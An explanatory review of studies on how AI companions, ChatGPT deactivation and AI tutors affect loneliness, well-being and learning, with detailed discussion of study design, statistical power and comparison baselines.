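*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they did so for companionship and how much they confided in them.

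On average, people who used chatbots 1 SD more intensively at the start used them 0.43 SD more intensively a year later, and they also used them more for companionship and confided in them more. But none of the three kinds of earlier use had a significant direct association with later well-being after the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and use at the second survey. The negative association was indirect, through that later use, and it was small, at 0.02 to 0.03 SD.

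The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company. At the second survey, people whose use was 1 SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each additional SD of time with others was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives an association of about −0.02 SD between chatbot use and well-being through time with others. However, all three were measured in the same survey. Someone who became depressed that spring might see fewer people and talk to chatbots more, which would produce the same associations.

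Zhang and colleagues tested how much the timing mattered by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey's answers. The simulated values are blends of the two surveys plus random noise, so they contain no new information about what changed first.

Everyone in the study had already used Character.AI for more than a month when they joined, and half had used it for over a year. Any harm from that earlier use would already have lowered their starting well-being, which the analysis adjusts for. The study is therefore better evidence about how sustained use compares with reduced use than about how using chatbots compares with never having used them.

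Almost 63% of participants also didn't return for the second survey, largely because they had left the recruitment website. Those who did return had started out as less happy and less intensive users. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it can't be relied on to fix differences they didn't measure. Because of this dropout, the lower average life satisfaction in the second survey, 4.41 compared with 4.99 on a 7-point scale, doesn't show that anyone became less satisfied.

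To support the displacement explanation, a study would need to recruit people before they first used a companion chatbot and survey them at least three times, preferably every month. It would have to show that chatbot use rose first, then time with friends fell, and then well-being fell. The researchers would also need to measure whatever else might lead a person to withdraw from friends and open the app, or randomize some part of the app's use.

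## What changes when regular users stop using AI?

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users of a technology to stop for a while and compare them with users who carry on. Because the participants already have the habit, researchers don't have to wait years for it to form. Of the four estimands, this design measures the effect of continuing rather than stopping now.

A trial that gives people a chatbot for the first time shows what happens to beginners, who are getting harder to find. Dora Zhao led the largest experiment described here in which people stopped using AI. In Dolan's *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026), she says that assistants were already common when her team planned the experiment. The team wanted to know what sustained use does.

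### The Facebook experiments

The design comes from research on social media. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people gave up Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. It followed a few smaller experiments and, with 2,897 participants, became the model for later work. People who quit spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with friends and family. Their well-being improved, they knew less about the news, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

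*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment from the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for the six weeks before the election, while the others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first of those weeks.

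The control group's short break reduced the difference between the groups from six weeks to five, but it made both groups feel that they were taking part in a study about quitting. Without it, the group with the longer break might have tried harder to give the answers it thought the researchers wanted, and the control group might have lost interest and dropped out.

Quitting Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes.

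The researchers also tracked some participants' phones to see what replaced the platforms. People who quit Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who quit Instagram moved all the saved time to other apps. The experiment therefore compared Facebook and Instagram mostly with other phone apps, and very little with time off the phone.

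Allcott and colleagues then analyzed the same data as if they had not run an experiment. They compared heavier with lighter users, and followed the same people over time, as most long-term studies of AI companions do. The errors from both methods went in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. This is a good reason to prefer a randomized break to another survey, although the data were about social media, not AI.

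The experiments have limits too. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited in 2020 completed the study. A result from one period also may not hold in another. The 2018 break reduced political polarization, but Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) found effects close to zero in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They also warn that longer breaks could have different effects.

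### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. All had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. About 84% named productivity as their most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

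The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to 14 days without AI assistants and 319 to one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. If someone used a different assistant on a phone, the researchers probably wouldn't have known unless the person admitted it.

Enforcement matters because people look for ways around a block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that users' output fell sharply after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, but soon recovered. It attributes the recovery to people getting around the ban. Someone who assumed the ban had worked might have concluded that Italians had quickly learned to manage without ChatGPT.

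In Zhao and colleagues' study, 263 people in the two-week group (85.9%) and 237 in the one-day group (74.3%) completed the final survey of the two-week period. Of those who completed it, 81.4% in the two-week group and 91.6% in the one-day group had kept to their break. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Statistically significant? |
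|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socializing, from daily surveys | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

Mood and broader psychological well-being didn't change significantly. The paper's abstract reports that people spent more time socializing, but the average difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between the groups widened from day to day, which is stronger evidence for the claim.

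People may have socialized more because they had more free time or because they had to ask someone for help. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people instead of an AI, such as by asking a relative for a recipe, so the answers don't show that asking for help explains most of the effect.

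The break reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, which is the result most relevant to cumulative influence. AI may take over more of a person's routine each year, so they would regain more contact with other people when they stop. But account age was not random, and people who signed up early may differ in other ways, such as having jobs with more colleagues to ask for help.

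The effect of stopping did not depend on how long people used AI each day. If AI made people lonely simply by taking up their time, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. A quick question that replaces a conversation could matter more than an hour spent editing a report. However, people estimated their own daily use, and those estimates may have been too rough to reveal a pattern.

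The larger gap at the follow-up doesn't show that the benefit grew. The −0.10 is an average over surveys taken during the break, while the −0.16 comes from one later survey that only 442 people answered. The difference between the two numbers could also easily be due to chance.

### Could 625 people reveal so small an effect?

Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of at least 0.30 SD, three times what they found. The standard calculation for comparing two equal groups once is

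people needed in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect in SDs. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the effect is real, which researchers call 80% power. An effect of 0.30 SD requires 15.7 / 0.09, or about 175 people per group. An effect of 0.10 SD requires 15.7 / 0.01, or about 1,570. With the 250 or so per group who finished this study, a simple comparison would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting 0.10 SD.

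Repeated measurement improves those odds. Someone's loneliness score on a particular day partly reflects a bad night's sleep or an argument, and McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, explains that taking several measurements averages out this kind of noise. Adjusting for a score from before the experiment also removes some of the lasting differences between people. If any two of a person's scores have a correlation of ρ, then with one survey beforehand and k surveys afterward, the number of people needed falls to this fraction of the original:

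(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k − ρ².

Suppose ρ is 0.7. With one later survey, the fraction is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so about 800 people per group are enough to detect 0.10 SD. With four later surveys, as in this study, it is 0.775 − 0.49 = 0.285, or about 450 per group. Each further survey helps less, because a person's scores tend to be similar.

The published result fits this pattern. If its p-value of 0.028 is two-sided, the standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, is about 0.045 SD. A single comparison of all 625 people would have had a standard error of 0.080 SD. The smaller standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the data fit anything from a modest reduction in loneliness to almost none.

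With that precision, the study had about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 SD. An estimate had to be at least 0.088 SD to be significant, so if the true effect were 0.05 SD, every significant estimate in the right direction would exaggerate it by at least 75%. Earlier experiments on social media may have exaggerated its effect in a similar way. Seven of them found an average improvement of 0.11 SD, while the far larger 2020 experiment found about half that or less.

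Averaging extra surveys also slightly changes what is measured, from the effect on the last day to the average effect over two weeks, which is smaller if the effect is still growing. And more surveys can't correct for a bias that affects all the answers.

### What else could explain the result?

Before the study, the researchers registered a simpler analysis that compared loneliness at the end of the break, adjusting for loneliness at the start. For their main result, they instead used every survey and added demographic information. They report that a version of the registered analysis, weighted to account for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction.

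This makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of model. But a less precise estimate of the same size can miss statistical significance. By the formula above, with only the 500 people who finished, an effect of 0.10 SD would be significant in the original analysis only if first and last loneliness scores had a correlation of about 0.83 or more. The researchers also tested loneliness and mood as separate hypotheses, as planned. A strict correction for two outcomes would double the p-value for loneliness to 0.056.

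Dropout could also have biased the result. More people left the one-day control group, perhaps because they could earn only $5.71 by keeping to their break, compared with $80 in the two-week group. If the extra dropouts were becoming less lonely anyway, losing them made the two-week break look better than it was. They amount to about 14% of the controls who would have remained if both groups had dropped out at the same rate. To erase the 0.10 SD gap, their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 SD more than that of the controls who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a difference of 0.1 SD would be enough to make the result nonsignificant. The extra dropouts may equally have been getting lonelier, in which case the study understates the effect.

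Imperfect compliance probably made the effect look smaller. If the people who broke the rules gained nothing, the effect on those who followed them was about 0.12 SD (0.10 divided by 0.81). But a single message to ChatGPT counted as a violation, and someone who sent only one in two weeks may have gained nearly as much as those who fully complied.

An effect of people's expectations is harder to rule out. Participants knew they had given up AI for two weeks, and those who had heard that chatbots make people lonely may have looked for signs of improvement. The control group's one-day break helps only a little, since those people knew they were back to normal from the second day. But participants didn't also report better moods, as they probably would have if they had wanted to please the researchers.

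The follow-up gives another reason for caution. Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported using AI less than the control group, by 0.43 SD, but ChatGPT records showed no significant difference. Only 326 people shared these records, which don't cover other assistants, so both results could be correct. Still, if taking part changed how people described their AI use, it may also have changed how they described their loneliness.

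The results also apply only to people who would quit for $40 a week. Someone whose job depends on AI might refuse, and so might someone who talks to it every night because they have nobody else. Stopping could be much worse for these people. OpenAI funded Zhao and colleagues' payments to participants, but it had no role in the design or analysis, and the result doesn't make its product look good.

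### Why stopping doesn't undo having started

The student with the AI tutor scored 66 if she kept using it, 58 if she stopped in April and 70 if she had never used it. The effect of having used it all year splits into two parts:

66 − 70 = (66 − 58) + (58 − 70), or −4 = 8 − 12.

A deactivation experiment estimates only the 8 points. She already lost the 12 points through her earlier use, and she doesn't regain them when she stops using the app. Similarly, someone who spent a year of evenings with a companion chatbot instead of joining a choir won't have the friends she would have made in the choir, even if she deletes the chatbot today.

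Earlier benefits can also last. If an AI taught someone enough French to make friends in Paris, she keeps the French and the friends when she stops using the AI. A two-week break would show almost none of that benefit.

Some effects of AI use fade quickly after people stop, while others remain. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days. The ChatGPT group did better while they had access but showed no clear advantage after losing it. A month later, their ideas still resembled one another more than the control group's did (0.39 against 0.33 on a similarity measure from a language model). With about 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only performance differences of roughly 0.7 SD or more, so a smaller gain or loss may also have remained.

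People can also do worse just after losing AI than people who never had it. In a reading experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had an AI's help before doing the last three problems alone, and 83 formed a control group. The AI group solved 76% of those three problems and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped more. They may have learned less or been annoyed at losing the AI, and a test taken straight afterward can't separate the two.

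A longer break would give frustration time to fade, but people may also plan around a break they know will end. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without AI for four working days. Some put off tasks until the study was over, and others accepted lower-quality work. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but working hours in Zhao and colleagues' experiment may have stayed the same because people got less done in that time or left the hardest jobs for later.

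Withdrawal and novelty push the results in opposite directions. Frustration in the first few days makes life without AI look worse than it would be for someone who had never used it, and habit probably strengthens this effect. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) attributes about a third of social media use to addiction, and if AI use is similar, part of what people miss at first is the habit itself. But novelty can make life without AI look better, because a two-week break can feel like a holiday or a challenge, and people may make an effort to see friends that they wouldn't keep up for a year.

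In Oh and colleagues' study, many participants felt that asking a person for help was a burden, but some found the help better than an AI's. One thought people would talk to each other more if the break lasted a year. Zhao and colleagues' daily surveys are consistent with this, since the difference in social interactions grew by 0.014 SD a day. At that rate, it would exceed 5 SD after a year, which is implausibly large. The growth must therefore slow down or reverse at some point, but two weeks of data can't show when.

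## How do AI companions compare with human company, a diary or a game?

Deactivation experiments take AI away from people who already use it. Other researchers have done the reverse, asking people to talk to a chatbot for weeks. The comparison group's task ranges from nothing to texting a fellow student.

Having no companion at all is probably the easiest alternative for an AI companion to beat. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a six-week trial by De Freitas and others of a companion app designed for well-being. College students with the app became less lonely than students without it, and felt more connected to their university. But the students with the app also had a new daily activity and a reason to expect to feel better, either of which might have helped.

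### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. Both groups typed alone at a screen and sent in screenshots as proof. Participants did their assigned activity an average of 6.6 days a week.

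Among the 155 people who finished, the researchers found no significant differences in loneliness or in social health, which they measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with relationships. They don't report effect sizes or intervals for these results. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more. It would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the 0.10 SD that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI assistants.

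One difference was that after a week, the Replika group had a stronger desire for company and support, at 1.95 on a 5-point scale compared with 1.46 in the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks and had gone by day 21. Replika may have given people an appetite for company or left them feeling that they lacked it. The questions covered only whether people wanted someone to talk to, so the answers can't distinguish these explanations.

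People who saw Replika as more humanlike also tended to say it had improved their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. But seeing it as humanlike was not significantly associated with their social health scores. Someone who says a chatbot has improved her friendships has to imagine what they would be like without it, and her answer may just reflect her fondness for the chatbot.

Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, compared with 14 of 65 in the Replika group who said they had kept using the app. This is evidence against the idea that most people who try AI companions get hooked, although a daily puzzle is a demanding comparison.

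The word games also remove displacement from the comparison. Both groups gave up ten minutes a day, so if those minutes would have gone to calling friends, both groups missed those calls. The trial therefore estimates how the effects of chatting with Replika differ from those of playing a word game.

### A fellow student, a chatbot or one sentence a day

In a 2026 study in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three activities for two weeks. Some texted another student in the study every day, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and others wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

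404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups. The chatbot, Sam, therefore did about as well as the journal and about 7 percentage points worse than a fellow student. Both comparisons involve the same chatbot, the same two weeks and the same kind of student, so only the choice of baseline explains the difference.

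"About as good as the journal" is a rough finding, because a study with groups of around 100 could easily miss a difference of 0.3 SD. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Every group was given something to do, so the 2% change could be a small benefit of journaling or just what happens as students settle in.

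According to UBC Psychology, students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but this didn't make them less lonely two weeks later.

De Freitas questions whether the human comparison was fair. The students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. In a 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did. The two results may not conflict, because that stranger was anonymous and contact ended after the experiment, while Li's students were texting someone on the same campus who might become a friend. Petrova reports that a third of those in the human group exchanged contact details.

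Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. Two students who text each other may also both benefit, so if one switches to a chatbot, the other loses a conversation, and the chatbot user's loneliness score doesn't measure that loss.

### When the other group carries on using AI

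In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), 149 people completed a five-week study. Of these, 89 spent at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about matters such as stress and relationships. The other 60, the comparison group, used AI and the internet as they normally would. About 38% of the comparison group had been using one of these chatbots more than once a week before the study, so the study compares emotional use of AI with ordinary life that includes some AI use.

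Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the group assigned to emotional use. The researchers measured change as a percentage of the starting score, not as the share of people who became attached. For someone who began at 2 on the 5-point scale, 33% would be about two-thirds of a point. The abstract gives no interval for this estimate.

Also, the first group rated the chatbot the researchers had assigned them, while the comparison group rated AI in general. It's easier to grow attached to a particular chatbot, especially one you barely knew at the start, than to a whole technology. The weekly surveys didn't include a loneliness scale, so the study can't show whether the attachment came with more or less loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano report that the people assigned to emotional use didn't become more dependent on AI and came to like spending time with other people more.

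### Making one chatbot warmer or colder

The largest of these studies, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), compares different versions of one chatbot. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

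A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern of changes to those numbers, called a steering vector, that made the model more "relationship-seeking." It joked more, simulated emotions, confided in the user and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers added this pattern at a chosen strength, λ. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is very warm, and at −1, where the researchers subtract the pattern, it is formal and distant.

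Instructing a chatbot to be warm would have been easier than steering it, but users can talk it out of such instructions. In a test where simulated users asked chatbots to change their manner, those with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Without steering, participants in a four-week trial might gradually make a cold chatbot friendly.

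The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five strengths. They also randomized whether people discussed their feelings or debated UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered previous conversations.

People rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 9.5), but no more helpful (0.2 points, −1.9 to 2.3). More warmth wasn't always better, though. To describe how a response changes with the strength of a treatment, which is called a dose-response curve, Kirk and colleagues used an equation of the form

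average rating = β₀ + β₁λ + β₂λ² + β₃λ³.

Engagement ratings rose with warmth and then fell (β₁ was positive, while β₂ and β₃ were negative). For example, the made-up curve 60 + 6λ − 3λ² − 4λ³ has this shape.

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 55 | 56.75 | 60 | 61.75 | 59 |

In the trial, engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth level of around λ = 0.5. Researchers who compared only that level with the ordinary model would conclude that warmth makes a chatbot more engaging, while those who tested only λ = 1 would conclude that it makes a chatbot less engaging. The median of the 2025 models that the trial's researchers scored was equivalent to λ = 0.28, and models had been getting warmer since 2023.

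### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep seeking an experience they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likable people found the chatbot after each conversation. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week about that week's conversations ending.

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of the week rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions. Over the month, it was 6.0 points higher with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version were also 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5) more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

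The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the end of the study more than a growing dependence. The gap between warm and cold versions is better evidence of dependence, since everyone was about to lose their chatbot. But a behavioral test didn't clearly support that evidence. At the end, 44% of people chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, with no significant difference overall between warm and cold versions.

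The researchers also looked at each person's trend and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For warm, emotional conversations compared with cold, political ones, the estimate is one for every 11. They call these figures the "number needed to harm," which is a strong term because they counted any upward or downward trend, however slight, and didn't show that the people in this group came to any harm.

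### What the warm and cold versions can show about well-being

After four weeks, people who used warm and cold versions of the chatbot had almost identical emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small differences, which the word-game trial couldn't do. However, everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, as in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial, so it tests only whether the chatbot's warmth matters.

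Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of talking to the chatbot at all by comparing people who used it for a month with people who had only one session. People who discussed their feelings for a month had about the same emotional health as the one-session group (0.01 SD better, −0.04 to 0.07), and people who debated politics for a month were 0.09 SD better off. (The paper's interval for the second figure, 0.08 to 0.25, looks like a misprint because 0.09 is so far from its center.) But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month, and people who sign up for a month may differ from those who sign up for one session.

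The abstract's claim that four weeks of AI use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health is therefore too strong. The randomized results show that extra warmth had no clear benefit. The only evidence about AI use itself comes from the weaker comparison, which suggests a small benefit from arguing about politics.

The only significant difference in health between randomized groups was that people who discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 SD (−0.11 to −0.01). Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who have emotional conversations may miss out on something better. That would apply to someone choosing between confiding in a chatbot and debating UK policy with it, but probably few people face that choice.

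### A year with a chatbot for new mothers

A much longer trial tested Rosie, a chatbot that provides health information rather than companionship. It answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development (*Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*). Norell and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups to Rosie or to a monthly children's book club (Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*). All were pregnant or had a baby under six months old.

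After twelve months, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher than the book club group for anxiety (−0.77 to 0.96) on a 21-point scale, and 0.23 points lower for depression (−1.05 to 0.59) on a 27-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant. The median starting scores were only 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression, so at least half the participants couldn't have improved by more than that. By contrast, Therabot's users had clinically significant symptoms to begin with, and their depression scores fell by 3.5 points more than those of people on a waiting list. The book club may also have helped parents, since it gave them books and optional contact with staff.

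Within the Rosie group, parents who used the chatbot more had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher (0.18 to 3.09). Nobody randomized how much they used it, and anxious parents probably ask more questions.

Participants who were pregnant when they joined reported 40% more pregnancy complications if they had Rosie (2% to 92% more). The researchers treat this as something to investigate further, since it didn't appear in their analysis over time and could be chance. Or Rosie may have made people better at recognizing symptoms. An AI that teaches people what to look for can make them look less healthy than a comparison group that has the same problems but doesn't notice them.

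### Why the results differ

The last column of the table gives the smallest difference each comparison had about an 80% chance of detecting. The figures are rough, and adjusting for people's earlier scores would reduce most of them somewhat.

| Study | Comparison | Length | Result for the chatbot group | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference in loneliness | 0.45 SD |
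| Li and colleagues | One-sentence journal | 14 days | Similar loneliness | 0.40 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Texting a student | 14 days | Smaller fall in loneliness | 0.40 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions | 4 weeks | Similar emotional and social health | 0.08 SD |
| Norell and colleagues | Children's book club | 12 months | Similar anxiety and depression | 0.28 SD |

The baseline matters in Li and colleagues' trial, but it can't explain every disagreement between trials. The six-week student trial and the French trial both compared chatbot use with ordinary life, yet the students became less lonely while the French adults reported becoming lonelier. Either the product or the people could account for the difference, since the student app was designed for well-being and students may respond differently from the general public.

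The effect of a trial's length is harder to isolate, because none of these studies randomly assigned people to a longer or shorter period of use. Norell and colleagues' trial lasted a year, but it also differed in the kind of chatbot, the participants and the baseline, so its result doesn't show that the benefits of companions fade.

Changes within a single trial are more informative. If Kirk and colleagues had stopped after the first conversation, they would have greatly overestimated how much people prefer a warm chatbot in the long run. Compared with a cold version, a warm one raised interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points after a month of conversations, but by a nonsignificant 1.3 points a month after a single conversation. This comparison is more reliable than the one about emotional health, because the researchers randomly assigned warm and cold versions within both studies.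 It assumes that people in the two studies respond to warmth similarly, but not that they were equally interested in companionship at the start.

Most of these participants also hadn't sought a companion. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so every day. If a companion made those 4% lonelier by 0.5 SD and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 SD, too small for any of the trials in the table to detect.

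People who choose an AI companion seem to respond differently from people who are assigned one. De Freitas describes a survey in which regular Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, whereas most of the people Guingrich and Graziano assigned to Replika stopped using it once the trial ended. Some of this difference is self-selection, since people who don't like Replika don't become regular users.

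Researchers could study people who want an AI companion by recruiting them just before they download one, then giving half of them access immediately and the rest three months later. The second group would be on a waiting list, with the same drawbacks as the one in the Therabot trial.

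## Do students learn as much from an AI tutor as from a human one?

Hundreds of randomized trials have measured how human tutoring affects test scores, so researchers know much more about this baseline than about an evening with a friend. But the estimates range from less than 0.2 to 2 standard deviations, and the same AI tutor can match or fall short of the human baseline depending on which estimate we use.

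### Where "two sigma" came from

In *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), the psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, or "sigmas." That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 98th percentile. People who build AI tutors still cite the figure. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* reports that pharmacy students who used an AI tutor scored higher than those who didn't. The students chose whether to use the tutor, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, but the paper presents the result as being in the same direction as Bloom's.

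Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024) traces Bloom's figure to the dissertations of two of his students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children to tutoring, ordinary class teaching or "mastery learning," which adds feedback and repeat quizzes to class teaching. After three weeks of lessons on probability or mapmaking, the tutored children outscored the ordinary classes by about 2 SD.

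However, the tutored children also got the feedback and repeat quizzes, and about an hour more teaching a week. The final test covered only those three weeks of material, which was new to everyone, and it's easier to produce a large effect when students start from nothing. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, estimate the effect of tutoring itself by subtracting the effect of mastery learning, which gives 1.91 − 1.06 = 0.85 SD. This assumes the two effects add together.

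A 2011 review by the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn gave a similar figure. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, reports that human tutors raised scores by an average of 0.79 standard deviations (SD) compared with no tutoring. Software that gave hints on each step of a solution raised them by 0.76 SD, and software that responded only to final answers by 0.31 SD. These averages imply that human tutors beat step-by-step software by just 0.03 SD, but in the ten comparisons that tested the two directly, the average advantage was 0.21 SD. The direct estimate is a better guide because the indirect one compares tutors from different studies, with different students and tests. However, only three of the ten differences were statistically reliable.

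Later reviews found smaller benefits from human tutoring. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) combined 89 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.29 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) found an effect of 0.42 SD across 265 trials. Among American programs that used standardized tests, the effect was 0.21 SD for programs with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for larger ones. Larger programs tend to have more students per tutor and fewer sessions.

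### One AI tutor, five verdicts

Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.30 SD compared with no tutoring.

| Source of the human baseline | Effect of human tutoring (SD) | AI minus human (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 2.00 | −1.70 |
| VanLehn | 0.79 | −0.49 |
| Kraft and colleagues, all trials | 0.42 | −0.12 |
| Nickow and colleagues | 0.29 | +0.01 |
| Kraft and colleagues, 1,000 students or more | 0.16 | +0.14 |

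The AI fails badly against Bloom's figure, matches typical tutoring and beats the tutoring that a large school district would probably manage to provide.

Even a comparison with the right baseline can mislead if the tests differ. According to Olney and colleagues, an earlier review of tutoring software found an average effect of 0.73 SD on tests researchers wrote themselves and 0.13 SD on standardized tests. Education Next reports equivalent figures of 0.84 and 0.27 SD for human tutors. Someone who compared the software's 0.73 with the human tutors' 0.27 would conclude that software was far better, though human tutors did better on both kinds of test. To avoid this, researchers need to give both kinds of tutor to similar students and use the same test.

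### A supervised AI in five British schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of this kind. Over seven weeks in 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 used Eedi's mathematics website in class. The site teaches in short units of multiple-choice questions.

1. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints and 74 to receive live tutoring by text chat.
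2. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the site showed a hint or opened a chat, depending on the pupil's group.
3. For each chat, the site randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM, an AI that Google had adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it.
4. The pupil tried the same question again, answered further questions if necessary, and then moved on to the next topic.

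The table shows the estimated success rates after each kind of help.

| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any question right before the unit ended | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

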